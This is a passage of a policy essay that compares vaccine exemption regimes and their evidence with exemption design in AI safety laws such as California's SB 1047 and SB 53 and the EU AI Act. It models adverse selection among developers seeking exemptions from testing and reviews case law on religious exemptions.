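Since 2015, Michigan has required parents to attend an education session at their local health department before they can obtain a nonmedical vaccine exemption. Exemptions fell by about a third in the first year, then partly rebounded over the next few years. This suggests that the session deterred parents who mainly wanted to avoid the trouble of vaccination but changed fewer minds among committed objectors, whose numbers kept growing. Parents may also have become used to the procedure.

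Exemptions can also keep spreading under a fairly demanding procedure, as vaccine exemptions did in Texas. When the state began to accept philosophical objections in 2003, it required parents to request a form from the state health department and swear an affidavit. The share of public schools with high exemption rates still tripled between 2012 and 2018, as described in the previous section. An additional step can lower the number of exemptions at any given level of public opinion, but it cannot keep opinion from changing.

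### California's repeal

California's SB 277 ended nonmedical exemptions from school-entry vaccine requirements from July 2016. The share of kindergartners with all required vaccines rose from 92.8% in 2015 to 95.1% in 2017. Since coverage might have risen anyway, Nyathi and colleagues estimated what would have happened without the repeal.

They used a method called synthetic control, which is designed for cases where only one place has adopted a policy. An algorithm assigns a weight to each of the other states, so that their weighted average tracks California as closely as possible before the repeal. Most states get a weight near zero, and three to five supply nearly all of the comparison. The weighted average then continues past 2016 and stands in for a California that kept its exemptions:

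effect of repeal = change in California − change in synthetic California

Nyathi and colleagues checked whether California's gain in vaccination coverage could be due to chance by repeating the calculation for every other state, as though each had also repealed its exemptions in 2016. California's gain was the second largest of 43. North Dakota's was slightly larger, at 3.6 points against California's 3.3, although the researchers found no new state vaccination policy there. Coverage fluctuates more in small states, so North Dakota's result does not refute the finding, but it shows that changes this large occasionally happen without a repeal.

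They also compared counties in California with counties in other states before and after the repeal. This design, known as difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the repeal. The table gives both sets of estimates in percentage points.

| Outcome | State comparison | County comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccination coverage | +3.3 (MMR) | +4.3 (all required vaccines) |
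| Nonmedical exemptions | −2.4 | −3.9 |
| Medical exemptions | +0.4 | +2.4 |

Coverage rose in both comparisons, but they differ widely on how many families moved to a medical exemption. The increase in medical exemptions equals about a sixth of the fall in nonmedical ones in the state comparison and about three-fifths in the county comparison. The most likely reason is that an average of counties gives a small county as much weight as Los Angeles, and medical exemptions grew most in some rural places. In Plumas County, which has fewer than 19,000 people, they rose from 1.0% to 10.3% of kindergartners. The state estimate better describes what happened to the average child, but the county estimate is more useful for identifying where outbreaks could start.

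The fall in exemptions explains only part of the gain in coverage. In the state comparison, exemptions of both kinds fell by a net 2.0 points, but coverage rose by 3.3. The remaining gain presumably came from children who had been in school with neither an exemption nor complete vaccinations. In 2015 California also began teaching school administrators the rules on conditional admission, which lets a child start school while catching up on vaccines. Nyathi and colleagues consider that programme too limited to affect their estimates much, but it began so close to the repeal that it could account for some of the gain.

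Vaccination coverage rose most in the counties where it had been lowest before the repeal, which were also where outbreaks were most likely. The number of counties below the range needed for herd immunity fell from 24 to 12. Some of this improvement may have happened without the repeal, because a county with an unusually bad year tends to do better in a later one. Coverage fell in 12 of the 57 counties studied. The data end two years after the repeal, too early to show whether the gains lasted.

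### The market in medical exemptions

The wording of SB 277 helped increase the number of medical exemptions. *School Vaccine Coverage and Medical Exemption Uptake* (Correira, Kamstra and colleagues, 2024) points out that the law let doctors grant them for reasons that are not recognised grounds for avoiding a vaccine, such as a family's medical history. A parent with an objection-based reason could therefore get an incapacity-based exemption from any doctor willing to write one.

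Some doctors made a business of charging families for exemptions, sometimes for children they had never treated before, and the state medical board later disciplined several of them. Because parents could go to any doctor in the state, a few willing doctors could supply many families. The doctors profited from these exemptions, but the children and others at their schools bore the risk of infection.

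This was letter-of-the-law avoidance, which satisfies a rule's wording but defeats its purpose. It also made the statistics less informative, because a child with a damaged immune system and a child whose parents had paid a sympathetic doctor were both counted as medical exemptions. In 2012, the vaccine researchers Daniel Salmon and Neal Halsey had argued that exemptions on invalid medical grounds can lend support to unfounded fears about vaccine safety, according to CIDRAP's *Study: Medical vaccine exemptions rise where they're easier to get*.

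California responded in 2019 with SB 276, which requires doctors to use a standard form and state health officials to review exemptions at schools where fewer than 95% of pupils are vaccinated, as well as those written by doctors who issue five or more in a year. A doctor who writes four a year for pupils at schools above the vaccination threshold is therefore exempt from automatic review. Officials can revoke an exemption that does not meet recognised medical criteria. Medical exemptions among kindergartners later fell back to roughly their level before the repeal.

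Nyathi and colleagues compare this central review with the rules then in place in Mississippi and West Virginia, which also allowed no nonmedical exemptions. West Virginia still had the highest MMR coverage in the country in 2025–26.

### New York and Vermont

New York abolished nonmedical exemptions in June 2019, after two large measles outbreaks. The repeal took effect immediately and, unlike those in California, Maine and Connecticut, made no transitional provision for pupils who already held an exemption. Pupils had 14 days to show that they had complied or had started the required vaccinations.

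Correira and colleagues examined 3,632 schools outside New York City from 2012–13 to 2021–22. They used an interrupted time-series design, which fits the trend before a law and measures how far later results depart from it. Mean coverage rose by 5.5 points in non-public schools, with further gains of 1.0 point a year, and by 0.9 points in public schools, with further gains of 0.3 points a year. Public schools had little room to improve because their average coverage was already 97.6%, compared with 84.1% in non-public schools. Medical exemptions fell by 0.1 points in the first year and slightly more in each year after that.

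The study has no comparison group in another state, and the pandemic began during the first school year under the new law. But coverage had been falling for years before the repeal, and the pandemic would probably have lowered it further, so neither the earlier trend nor the pandemic is an obvious explanation for a rise.

The school figures also include children who had neither full vaccination nor an exemption. Their average share of pupils across non-public schools rose from about 6% before the repeal to nearly 10% in 2021–22, but the enrolment-weighted average fell from about 7.5% to 4.6%. Small schools account for this difference, which suggests that many of them stopped accepting exemptions but continued to admit children who were not fully vaccinated. Some of those children may have been partway through a catch-up schedule. Others may have gone from a legal exemption to non-compliance,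 which a count of medical exemptions would miss.

Vermont had two nonmedical exemptions, and a 2015 law abolished the philosophical one but kept the religious one. Religious exemptions, which had been rare, soon covered several per cent of kindergartners. Since it is unlikely that so many families had just become religious, most of the new claimants had probably objected on other grounds and used the form that was still available.

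Even so, not every family switched. Nyathi and colleagues estimate that Vermont's total nonmedical exemptions fell by 2.8 points compared with its synthetic control, the largest fall of any state in their analysis. That total includes religious exemptions, so it would not have changed if every family with a philosophical exemption had obtained a religious one. Some parents evidently vaccinated their children, left the school system or were unwilling to claim a faith they did not have.

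### Why parents switched in some states and not others

California and New York differed most clearly in the exemption that remained. California widened the grounds for a medical exemption in the same law that abolished the nonmedical one. New York narrowed the grounds soon after its repeal, with regulations that defined a medical exemption and required strict documentation. Correira and colleagues suggest that these regulations explain why medical exemptions fell there. In Vermont, the remaining exemption required a statement of religious belief, which officials could hardly verify.

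Whether objectors switch to the remaining exemption therefore seems to depend on whether it requires evidence they do not have. Requiring medical evidence is not enough to prevent switching if the family chooses the doctor who supplies it and nobody checks the result. Across a wider set of states, medical exemptions were also more common where they were easier to get, according to CIDRAP's report on the 2012 research.

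Three states are too few to settle the matter. New York gave families no time to arrange a medical exemption before the law took effect, whereas Californians had about a year after SB 277 was signed. The states also differed in public opinion and enforcement. None of these studies followed individual children, so they cannot show whether the same families account for both the fall in nonmedical exemptions and the rise in medical ones. Even so, the size and timing of California's rise in medical exemptions are hard to explain unless some families switched from one type to the other.

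AI developers may have more alternatives than parents do. If lawmakers removed a research exclusion, a company might split a training run to stay under a compute threshold, or declare a new model similar to one already tested. But because there are so few developers, regulators could trace substitutions directly by comparing the exemptions each company used before and after the change.

### The costs of repeal

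Some families respond to a repeal by taking their children out of school. California's mandate does not apply to home-based private schools or to independent study without classroom teaching, so parents who refuse vaccines can use those options instead. Their children lose the ordinary benefits of school, and the parents may have to give up paid work. Families who can afford neither home teaching nor a sympathetic doctor face the most pressure to comply.

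Withdrawals can also make a repeal look more effective than it was. Suppose a school has 100 pupils, of whom 84 are vaccinated, 10 are exempt and 6 have incomplete records. If all 10 exempt pupils leave, coverage among the remaining 90 rises to 93%, although no additional pupils have been vaccinated. Researchers cannot separate this effect from real gains using school data alone. Removing unvaccinated children from classrooms reduces transmission there, but they may still meet one another in home-schooling groups and be as exposed as before.

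Strict mandates can also provoke political opposition that weakens them. In Leicester in 1885, at least 80,000 people attended a demonstration against compulsory vaccination. In Gloucester, the local board stopped prosecuting parents in 1887, and within a decade nearly 85% of the city's children were unvaccinated. Smallpox then infected at least 1,981 people there in 1896 and killed 434. A door-to-door campaign performed nearly 35,000 vaccinations in two months, in a city of 42,000. Yet Newsom Kerr writes that anti-vaccination candidates won every contested seat on the council and the board at the next election. The city soon stopped enforcement again.

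The reaction to American repeals has been milder so far. Opponents of SB 277 in California failed to gather enough signatures for a referendum. Opponents in Maine forced a vote in March 2020, but voters kept the repeal by nearly three to one. Opponents have also challenged repeals in court as violations of religious freedom.

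## Who asks for exemptions

Stricter exemption rules affect families differently depending on why their children are unvaccinated. Some parents are convinced that vaccines are harmful or wrong and will go to great trouble to avoid them. Others have no strong view and sign a form because it takes less time than a visit to a clinic. Many families have nothing against vaccines and never apply for an exemption, but lack insurance, time off work or a regular doctor. A harder application procedure mainly deters parents who wanted to avoid the clinic visit.

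### Conviction, convenience and access

In schools with many exemptions, most parents who claim one say they object to vaccination. Pottinger, Jacobs and colleagues surveyed parents at nine Arizona elementary schools in areas where more than 10% of kindergartners were exempt (*Parental attitudes and perceptions associated with childhood vaccine exemptions in high-exemption schools*, 2018). Few exempting parents gave reasons of convenience, even though Arizona required only a simple form and a signature. Of the 91 who gave a reason, 82 did not believe their child should get shots, six had not had time to see a doctor and three had lost the child's records. If they had another baby, 18% of exempting parents would want it to have every vaccine, compared with 88% of the other parents.

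The survey probably understates how many parents sought exemptions for convenience. Only 14.4% of households replied, and parents with strong views may have been the most willing to answer. Some respondents may also have claimed a conviction rather than admit they had lost a card. Michigan's exemptions dropped after the state began requiring an education session, which suggests that parents without firm objections made up a larger share of those seeking exemptions there.

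Some children with exemptions are fully vaccinated. *Support for immunization registries among parents of vaccinated and unvaccinated school-aged children* describes a survey of parents whose children were exempt according to school records. Of the 391 who replied, 86 said their child was fully vaccinated. Those parents may have signed an exemption because their paperwork was late, or vaccinated the child afterwards. These exemptions don't reduce protection, and they could be one reason exemptions have recently risen faster than vaccination coverage has fallen.

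Families who fall short of school vaccine requirements without applying for an exemption outnumber those who have one. In 2023–24, 4.0% of American kindergartners were neither exempt nor fully vaccinated against measles, mumps and rubella, while 3.3% had an exemption from some vaccine, according to *Coverage with Selected Vaccines and Exemption Rates Among Children in Kindergarten*. Many of the non-exempt children were probably catching up, since 2.6% of kindergartners in the 31 states that reported the figure were attending provisionally or during a grace period. Others may have missed a vaccine by accident, which abolishing exemptions would not prevent. *Provider Preference, Logistical Challenges, or Vaccine Hesitancy*, an interview study of school vaccination in Sydney, calls some families "accidentally non-consenting" because they overlooked the consent form or left it until the last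 minute.

### Income, education and type of school

Poor children are more likely to miss vaccines. In *Socioeconomic Disparities in Childhood Vaccination Coverage in the United States*, Lv, Long and colleagues (2025) analysed records of 18,032 children aged 19 to 35 months in 2023. Children below the poverty line had 0.44 times the odds of being up to date on seven vaccines as children in the highest income group. If 84% of the highest-income children were up to date, about 70% of the poor children would be. The odds were 0.27 times as high for uninsured children as for privately insured ones, and 0.35 times as high for children whose mothers had less than 12 years of schooling as for children of college graduates. Lv and colleagues call the absolute disparities very small, but they rely on an inequality index that tends to give low values when coverage is high.

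*Sociodemographic predictors of vaccination exemptions on the basis of personal belief* (Yang, Delamater and colleagues, 2016) found that exemptions in California were instead more common in areas with higher incomes, and also in areas with a larger White population. The share of pupils with these exemptions doubled from 1.54% in 2007 to 3.06% in 2013. Education did not predict the 2013 rate, but exemptions grew more slowly in better-educated areas. The study compared areas, so it does not establish which families in a rich area claimed the exemptions.

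Both patterns can occur in one region. In 13 Northern California counties, under-immunisation was more common both in neighbourhoods with more poverty and in those with more graduate degrees, according to 2 Minute Medicine, a site that summarises medical research. An official could not tell from the vaccination rate alone whether a neighbourhood needed a clinic or a stricter exemption form.

Vaccine exemption rates varied more between types of school than income alone would suggest. From 2000 to 2014, they averaged 2.1% in California's public kindergartens and 8.7% in private ones with alternative teaching methods, according to *Trends in Personal Belief Exemption Rates Among Alternative Private Schools* (2017). In Waldorf schools, which follow the educational ideas of Rudolf Steiner, the average was 45.1%. Crooked Timber's *California Vaccination Exemptions by Type of School* (2015) gives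 a median of 44% for the state's sixteen Waldorf schools in 2014–15, but lower rates in Catholic schools than in public ones, so neither private schooling nor religion explains the pattern. Parents with similar views about health and education probably choose the same schools, which concentrates exemptions.

Newer evidence on who claims exemptions is less clear-cut. Boyce, Blackburn and Duza (2026), in *Social Identities and Vaccine Exemptions in the United States*, surveyed 1,042 parents of children aged five or younger in August and September 2025.

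| Group of parents | Share reporting a nonmedical exemption |
|---|---|
| High school diploma or less | 7.3% |
| Bachelor's degree | 4.2% |
| Graduate degree | 10.4% |
| Household income below $50,000 | 4.8% |
| Household income $100,000–$149,999 | 9.4% |
| Household income $200,000 or more | 7.7% |
| Democrats | 4.0% |
| Republicans | 11.5% |
| Not hesitant about vaccines at all | 1.4% |
| Very hesitant about vaccines | 26.9% |

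Hesitancy was by far the best predictor of reporting a nonmedical exemption. After adjustment for the other characteristics, very hesitant parents had about 27 times the odds of parents who were not hesitant (95% confidence interval 9 to 77). The difference between the parties was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because party affects exemptions mainly through hesitancy. Only 72 parents in the survey reported a nonmedical exemption, so the figures for education and income could easily change in another sample.

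Objectors also differ in how willing they are to deal with officials, so the same procedure can be much harder for some than for others. *The influence of social class and institutional relationships* reports interviews with vaccine-hesitant mothers in states where the only nonmedical exemption was religious. One middle-class mother described an online church that sold lifetime membership for about $75, and said her daughter's daycare had accepted the certificate without questions. Working-class mothers with the same objections were more reluctant to claim a religious exemption because they worried that the state might intervene in their families. In Michigan, health staff interviewed for *Methods of Current Practice* said that some parents called their objection religious because doing so shortened the required discussion.

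### The campaigns over SB 1047 and SB 53

Many companies that seek exemptions from AI law have lawyers and access to legislators. The 2024 dispute over California's SB 1047 involved several kinds of these companies. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost at least $100 million to train, along with expensive modified versions. CSIS describes one of the bill's most controversial provisions as a "kill switch", a duty to be able to shut down a model and its derivatives. The bill would also have placed duties on companies that operate large computing clusters.

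Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, argued that they could not comply. Meta, which released its Llama models this way, told the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, in June 2024 that developers could not release models openly if they might be liable for what other people did with them. The kill switch requirement posed a similar problem, because a developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. Legislators accepted this incapacity-based argument and limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. The argument does not justify exempting open models from testing before release, which is just as feasible for them as for closed models and arguably more important, because nobody can recall an open model.

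Opposition from start-ups and their investors centred on the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. They argued that the threat of liability would discourage the release of open models, on which many start-ups build their products, and that the law should punish people who misuse a model instead of those who develop it. Hardly any start-up spends $100 million on training a model, so the threshold already exempted nearly all of them, and they wanted lighter rules for the developers that supply their models. Andreessen Horowitz had a more direct interest because it had invested in model developers, including xAI and Mistral.

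Some academics argued for protecting university research. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote in Fortune in August 2024 that the bill would hurt researchers who depend on open models because they cannot afford to train their own. Li had co-founded a start-up that Andreessen Horowitz backed. Academics were divided, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio vocally supported the bill. The threshold also excluded university laboratories, so the concern was whether large companies would keep releasing models for them to study. Legislators could have addressed that concern by giving researchers access to models, without exempting the developers.

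When Newsom vetoed the bill, he warned that regulating only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. This argument against exempting small developers helped defeat a mandate on large ones, but it hardly suited opponents of the bill who wanted to protect small developers.

Lobbying over SB 53 the following year dealt with narrower points. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom proposing that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. This would have spared companies duplicate work, but it would also have let a voluntary agreement replace a state mandate. The law "was weakened after tech industry lobbying", according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). Legislators dropped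 the requirement for outside evaluation, as well as a clause that would have obliged the attorney general to propose measures to the legislature if smaller developers turned out to pose a substantial catastrophic risk.

### European model builders and the AI Act

During the AI Act negotiations in 2023, two European companies trying to catch up with American rivals, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, argued that the law should regulate the uses of AI and not the underlying models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for those models, initially without sanctions. CSIS reports that national governments were reluctant from the start to impose obligations on developers of frontier models.

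Their case was partly about industrial policy, since Europe had few model developers and rules designed for American giants might keep its own companies from growing. Regulating uses also makes sense when the danger depends on the setting, as it does with software that sorts job applications. It is less suitable for a model that can help someone build a weapon, because the person who misuses it will not register that use with a regulator.

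The final Act kept broadly worded duties for the largest models and left the details to the Code of Practice, so the dispute moved there. Industry representatives objected that the Code's requirement for outside evaluators went beyond the Act. Bengio, who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The Code kept the requirement but exempts similarly safe models and companies that cannot find qualified evaluators.

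### Large laboratories that supported regulation

Some of the largest developers have asked for rules that would apply mainly to themselves. In 2023 OpenAI called for the licensing of powerful models. In 2025 Anthropic proposed a transparency framework covering only the largest developers, and it endorsed SB 53 that September. Outsiders cannot always tell which developers a compute threshold applies to, because developers seldom publish their training compute. CSIS counts only three models above SB 53's threshold, all from OpenAI or xAI, based on May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI. The real number may be higher.

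On a favourable reading, these companies take the risks seriously and want assurance that their competitors will too. A company that spends months on safety tests falls behind one that skips them, and a mandate removes that disadvantage. Exempting small developers is consistent with this reading if the greatest dangers come from the largest models.

Large companies may support safety rules out of self-interest because the rules require little new work from them. The laws that passed stayed close to industry practice, so a company that has already published a safety framework has less to do than a less careful competitor of the same size. This motive is more plausible than the one critics often suspect, which is keeping out competitors. That would better explain support for licensing, which can delay any newcomer, than support for SB 53, which exempts small developers until they grow. Anthropic's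 proposal was among the lightest that CSIS compared, and it lacked the security requirements found in every other framework. CSIS cautions that companies may prefer light rules for their flexibility, without wanting to minimise safety.

A weak law can also benefit a company by displacing stronger ones. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would override some state laws on disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

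The draft provided for independent evaluators, who would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. But they could certify themselves, and the laboratories could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A company's general support for regulation is therefore weak evidence of its motives. Its position on provisions that would burden it, such as licensed evaluators or an official's power to delay a release, is better evidence.

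### When an exemption is worth seeking

A simple decision rule helps explain which developers will apply for an exemption. Suppose that a developer compares what it gains by avoiding a test with what it pays to get the exemption. It applies if

c + qL > a + pF

Here c is the compliance cost the company saves, q is the chance that the test would find a problem, and L is the company's loss if the test finds one, for instance from a delayed release. On the other side, a is the cost of applying, p is the chance that the authorities catch a false claim, and F is the penalty.

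Suppose c = 2, L = 100 and a = 5, all in millions of dollars, and nobody checks claims (p = 0). A safe developer with q = 0.02 gains 2 + 0.02 × 100 = 4, which is less than the application cost of 5, so it takes the test. A risky developer with q = 0.30 gains 2 + 0.30 × 100 = 32, so it applies. With these values, every developer that puts its chance of failing above 3% seeks the exemption.

Changing the cost of applying shows how paperwork affects the two developers.

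| Cost of applying (a) | Safe developer | Risky developer | Average q among applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Applies | Applies | 0.16 |
| 5 | Takes the test | Applies | 0.30 |
| 35 | Takes the test | Takes the test | No applicants |

Raising the cost of the paperwork from 1 to 5 halves the number of exemptions, but the one developer still untested is the risky one. This is adverse selection, in which the developers with the most to hide tend to be the keenest to seek exemptions. A regulator who looked only at the number of exemptions might mistake the change for a success. The extra paperwork gets one more developer tested but does not reduce the larger danger. Paperwork costing more than 32 would deter the risky developer, but also most applicants with a legitimate reason for an exemption.

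Penalties are more selective because they apply only to false claims, but they have to be large. Even if detection were certain, a fine of $3 million, the maximum for repeat violations in Illinois, would raise the risky developer's cost from $5 million to $8 million, far below its gain of $32 million. With a fine of $100 million, a detection rate above 27% would be enough to deter it.

The rule assumes that a company caught making a false claim pays the fine but still avoids the test. If it must then take the test as well, it keeps the gain only when nobody catches it, and the condition becomes

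(1 − p)(c + qL) > a + pF

A $3 million fine would now deter the risky developer if the detection rate were above about 77%. Small fines can therefore work if detection is likely and leads to a test.

Developers with safe models may also apply. A start-up with no compliance staff might save c = 10 by avoiding a test. Even with q = 0.02, its gain of 12 exceeds the application cost of 5, so it applies, although its model is as safe as that of the developer that took the test. If the state paid for testing, c would fall to zero. The start-up's gain would drop to 2, below the application cost, so it would take the test. The risky developer would still gain 30 and apply.

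Adverse selection also depends on what developers know about their own models, because q is the developer's estimate. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, which found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. A company that has never looked for a problem may sincerely expect to pass, and so have little reason to seek an exemption. A mandate would be especially useful in its case. If failing a test has no consequences, L is zero and risky developers have no more reason to apply than safe ones, but the test then achieves little.

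The rule applies best to waivers and self-declared exemptions, which each company has to claim. A threshold or scope exclusion exempts every company it covers, safe or risky, without an application. For those exemptions, *a* is closer to the cost of lobbying, which companies can share through a trade association.

### Evidence that could test the rule

The vaccination studies support only part of this argument. They indicate that inconvenience deters half-hearted applicants, while convinced objectors persist. They cannot show that the most dangerous applicants remain, because parents do not seek exemptions based on how infectious their child would be. AI developers, by contrast, may know a good deal about how their models would perform.

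A regulator could check for adverse selection most directly by giving a random sample of exempt models the same test that non-exempt models must take. If the exempt models failed more often than non-exempt models of similar size and purpose, that would support the prediction of adverse selection. Similar failure rates would count against it, provided that the test could detect the relevant dangers.

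Changes in the application procedure could also test the rule. If a regulator made the form more demanding and half of the applicants dropped out, the remaining applicants' models should perform worse, on average, than those of the companies that withdrew, if the rule holds. A subsidy for testing should have a similar effect, because companies concerned about cost would accept it and those worried about the result would not. If nearly all of them accepted, cost was probably their main motive for seeking exemptions.

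Existing safety ratings are only weak evidence for the prediction. CSIS reports that a tracker of the voluntary safety commitments companies made at Seoul in 2024 gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading laboratories a C or worse. Anthropic has also been among the companies more willing to accept legislation, which fits the prediction. But such ratings depend heavily on what a company publishes, and a company that already publishes a lot has less to lose from a law requiring publication. Anthropic's disclosure practices could therefore explain both its grade and its willingness to accept legislation.

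There are so few frontier developers that even good data may not settle the question statistically. Investigators could still learn from individual cases, particularly if a developer obtained an exemption and its model later caused harm. The developer's internal records from before the application could show whether it already knew of the problem and whether it sought the exemption for that reason.

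## Claims of conscience, belief and free speech

Nobody can examine a belief the way a second doctor can check an allergy. American courts ask only whether a person honestly holds a religious belief, not whether it is true. States and armies have tried several ways of testing sincerity, and each burdens sincere claimants differently from insincere ones.

### Testing sincerity

The least demanding test of sincerity is a signed declaration, like the one British parents could sign from 1908. It puts almost no burden on sincere objectors, but it does little to deter insincere ones, because a prosecutor can rarely prove that someone lied about a belief.

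Another method is to question the claimant. When Britain introduced conscription in 1916, local tribunals interviewed men who said their conscience forbade them to fight, and American draft boards later did the same. Interviews deter some insincere claimants, but they also favor people who speak well or belong to a church with a known pacifist tradition. Interviewers could therefore reject a sincere man with unusual beliefs and no documents, and accept a well-rehearsed impostor. In *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to exempt men who objected only to the Vietnam War rather than to all war, partly because conscience and political disagreement are so hard to tell apart that boards could hardly judge such claims fairly.

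A substitute duty removes the need for the interview by making the exemption more burdensome. Under conscription this duty was alternative service, such as hospital work. In 1977 West Germany let most conscripts choose civilian service by a simple written declaration, but its constitutional court struck the law down the following year. From 1984 most objectors again needed only a written application, but they had to serve 20 months as civilians, while soldiers served 15.

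Suppose *c* is the ordinary burden of complying, *s* is the burden of the substitute, and *k* is the additional burden of acting against one's conscience. An insincere claimant has no such burden (k = 0) and chooses the substitute only if s < c. A sincere objector chooses it if s < c + k. The substitute therefore separates the two groups when

c < s < c + k

If only the length of service mattered, a West German without objections would choose 15 months as a soldier over 20 months as a civilian. An objector would choose civilian service if avoiding the military were worth more than five extra months to him. Men with weaker but real objections would become soldiers, so the method is unfair to some sincere people too. It also fails in wartime, when 20 months in a hospital may be much safer than 15 at the front.

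Even a substitute duty that screens claimants well may not achieve the purpose of the original. An army with enough recruits can spare an objector, but an unvaccinated child who does community service can still spread measles. Likewise, charging a developer a fee instead of requiring a test does not make its AI model safer.

### When the constitution requires an exemption

A legislature may choose to exempt objectors. In the United States, courts can also order exemptions under the First Amendment, which protects the free exercise of religion. The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit set out the current rule in *Miller v. McDonald* (2026), a ruling on New York's school vaccination law.

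The starting point is *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990). Oregon had refused unemployment benefits to two men who lost their jobs after taking peyote, an illegal drug, in a religious ceremony. The Supreme Court held that a law binds believers like everyone else if it is neutral towards religion and generally applicable. Such a law needs only a rational connection to a legitimate aim. The Court warned that a stricter rule would invite claims for exemption from almost every civic duty, including compulsory vaccination.

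If a law is not neutral or not generally applicable, courts apply strict scrutiny. The state must show that the law serves an interest of the highest order and is narrowly tailored to it, which few laws achieve. Two decisions in 2021 made it easier for believers to argue that a law with exceptions is not general:

- In *Fulton v. City of Philadelphia*, the city had stopped working with a Catholic foster agency that would not certify same-sex couples. Its contract let an official grant exceptions at her sole discretion. The Court held that this power alone made the policy not generally applicable, even though she had never used it.
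- In *Tandon v. Newsom*, California had limited gatherings in private homes during the pandemic, including Bible study groups, but allowed more people into shops and hair salons. The Court held that strict scrutiny applies whenever a state treats comparable secular activity better than religious activity. Activities are comparable if they pose similar risks to the interest that the law protects.

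An exemption granted for a secular reason can give religious objectors a claim to their own exemption. This risk arises under *Fulton* when officials have broad power to grant waivers, and under *Tandon* when a fixed exemption permits as much danger as the religious exemption the state refuses. Legislators can reduce the risk under both rulings by defining exemptions with objective criteria that follow from the law's purpose.

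### The Amish schools in New York

*Miller* applies these rules to New York's repeal of its religious exemption in 2019. Three Amish schools had admitted unvaccinated pupils, and in 2022 the state fined them a total of $118,000. The maximum fine was $2,000 per violation, and each day an unvaccinated pupil attended counted as a violation. The state charged two of the schools for a single day per pupil, so their fines of $52,000 and $46,000 correspond to 26 and 23 children. The third school had produced no records. The state assumed that one child had attended for ten days and fined it $20,000.

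Relying on *Tandon*, the plaintiffs argued that New York exempts children for medical reasons, even though an unvaccinated child can spread measles regardless of why the child is unvaccinated. They added that the Amish are few and live apart, whereas children with medical exemptions live throughout the state.

The Second Circuit compared medical and religious exemptions as groups. It held that a medical exemption serves the law's aim of protecting health, because the vaccine would harm the exempted child, while a religious exemption works against that aim. The medical exemption covers specific vaccines and requires annual renewal, but the former religious exemption covered all vaccines for as long as the child was at school. Legislators had also heard that religious exemptions outnumbered medical ones by five to one. The Amish schools' isolation did not help their case, since nearly all their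 pupils were unvaccinated and the legislature had worried most about such clusters.

This reasoning is sound if the state's interest is health in general. It is less convincing if the interest is only to stop infection, because an unvaccinated child poses the same risk whatever the reason for the exemption. The result therefore depends largely on how broadly judges let a state describe its purpose, and also on strict rules for medical exemptions. The plaintiffs alleged that half the pupils at one school had medical exemptions, but the court said it could infer nothing without knowing the pupils' medical needs. If a state let doctors approve almost anyone, as California did for a time, religious objectors would have a better argument that officials were choosing which reasons to accept.

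The plaintiffs also relied on *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), in which the Supreme Court sided with parents who wanted to withdraw their children from lessons using LGBTQ-themed storybooks. Under that decision, strict scrutiny can apply even to a neutral, general law that substantially interferes with a child's religious development. In December 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the Second Circuit's first ruling against the Amish and told it to reconsider in light of *Mahmoud*. *Vaccines, Religious Liberty, and the GVR As Doctrinal Signal*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review Forum, notes that the Court had never before set aside a judgment upholding a vaccine mandate without religious exemptions.

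On June 30, 2026, the Second Circuit again ruled against the schools. It accepted that the burden might be serious, but held that a vaccination requirement does not teach children anything contrary to their parents' faith. The plaintiffs have asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, according to WKBW's *Chautauqua Co. Amish school at center of vaccine case*.

### West Virginia and Maine

West Virginia has a federal case and a dispute within the state. In the federal case, *Perry v. Marteney*, an online public school removed a girl because she was not fully vaccinated, which her parents oppose on religious grounds. The Defender's *CHD Urges Supreme Court to Protect West Virginians’ Religious Freedom*, from a group that opposes vaccine mandates, reports that a district court let her return, but a federal appeals court reversed that order 2–1 in April 2026. The family has asked the Supreme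 Court to hear the case.

The Perrys have a stronger argument about risk than the Amish schools do. West Virginia does not require vaccination for home-schooled children or for those in small informal schools, and some of these children presumably meet in person. A girl who studies online at home seems no more likely than they are to infect classmates. The appeals court still held that the Perrys were unlikely to win.

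The dispute within West Virginia began in January 2025, when Governor Patrick Morrisey ordered officials to allow religious exemptions from school vaccine requirements. The state's education department told schools to ignore the order and follow the statute. *West Virginia school vaccine requirements remain in effect as legal challenge continues* (Fields, 2026) reports that the order was still on hold in July 2026. In October the state's supreme court combined two cases on the question (Douglas, *Vaccine Cases Combined Before High Court*, 2026). The court also asked for oral argument and allowed the governor to intervene (News and Sentinel, *W.Va. Supreme Court could hear oral arguments in compulsory vaccine lawsuit appeal*, 2026).

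The US Supreme Court gave one recent hint of its views on December 3, 2026, when it refused a Maine father's emergency request to excuse his son from two required vaccines. Associated Press' *Supreme Court rejects emergency appeal for religious exemption* (2026) reports that Justices Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch would have granted the request. The father accepted that Maine may require vaccination but argued that his faith deserved the same treatment as other children's medical reasons, according to NPR's *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (2026). The order does not decide his lawsuit or the two petitions, and the Court needs only four votes to take up a case.

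### Free-speech claims against AI laws

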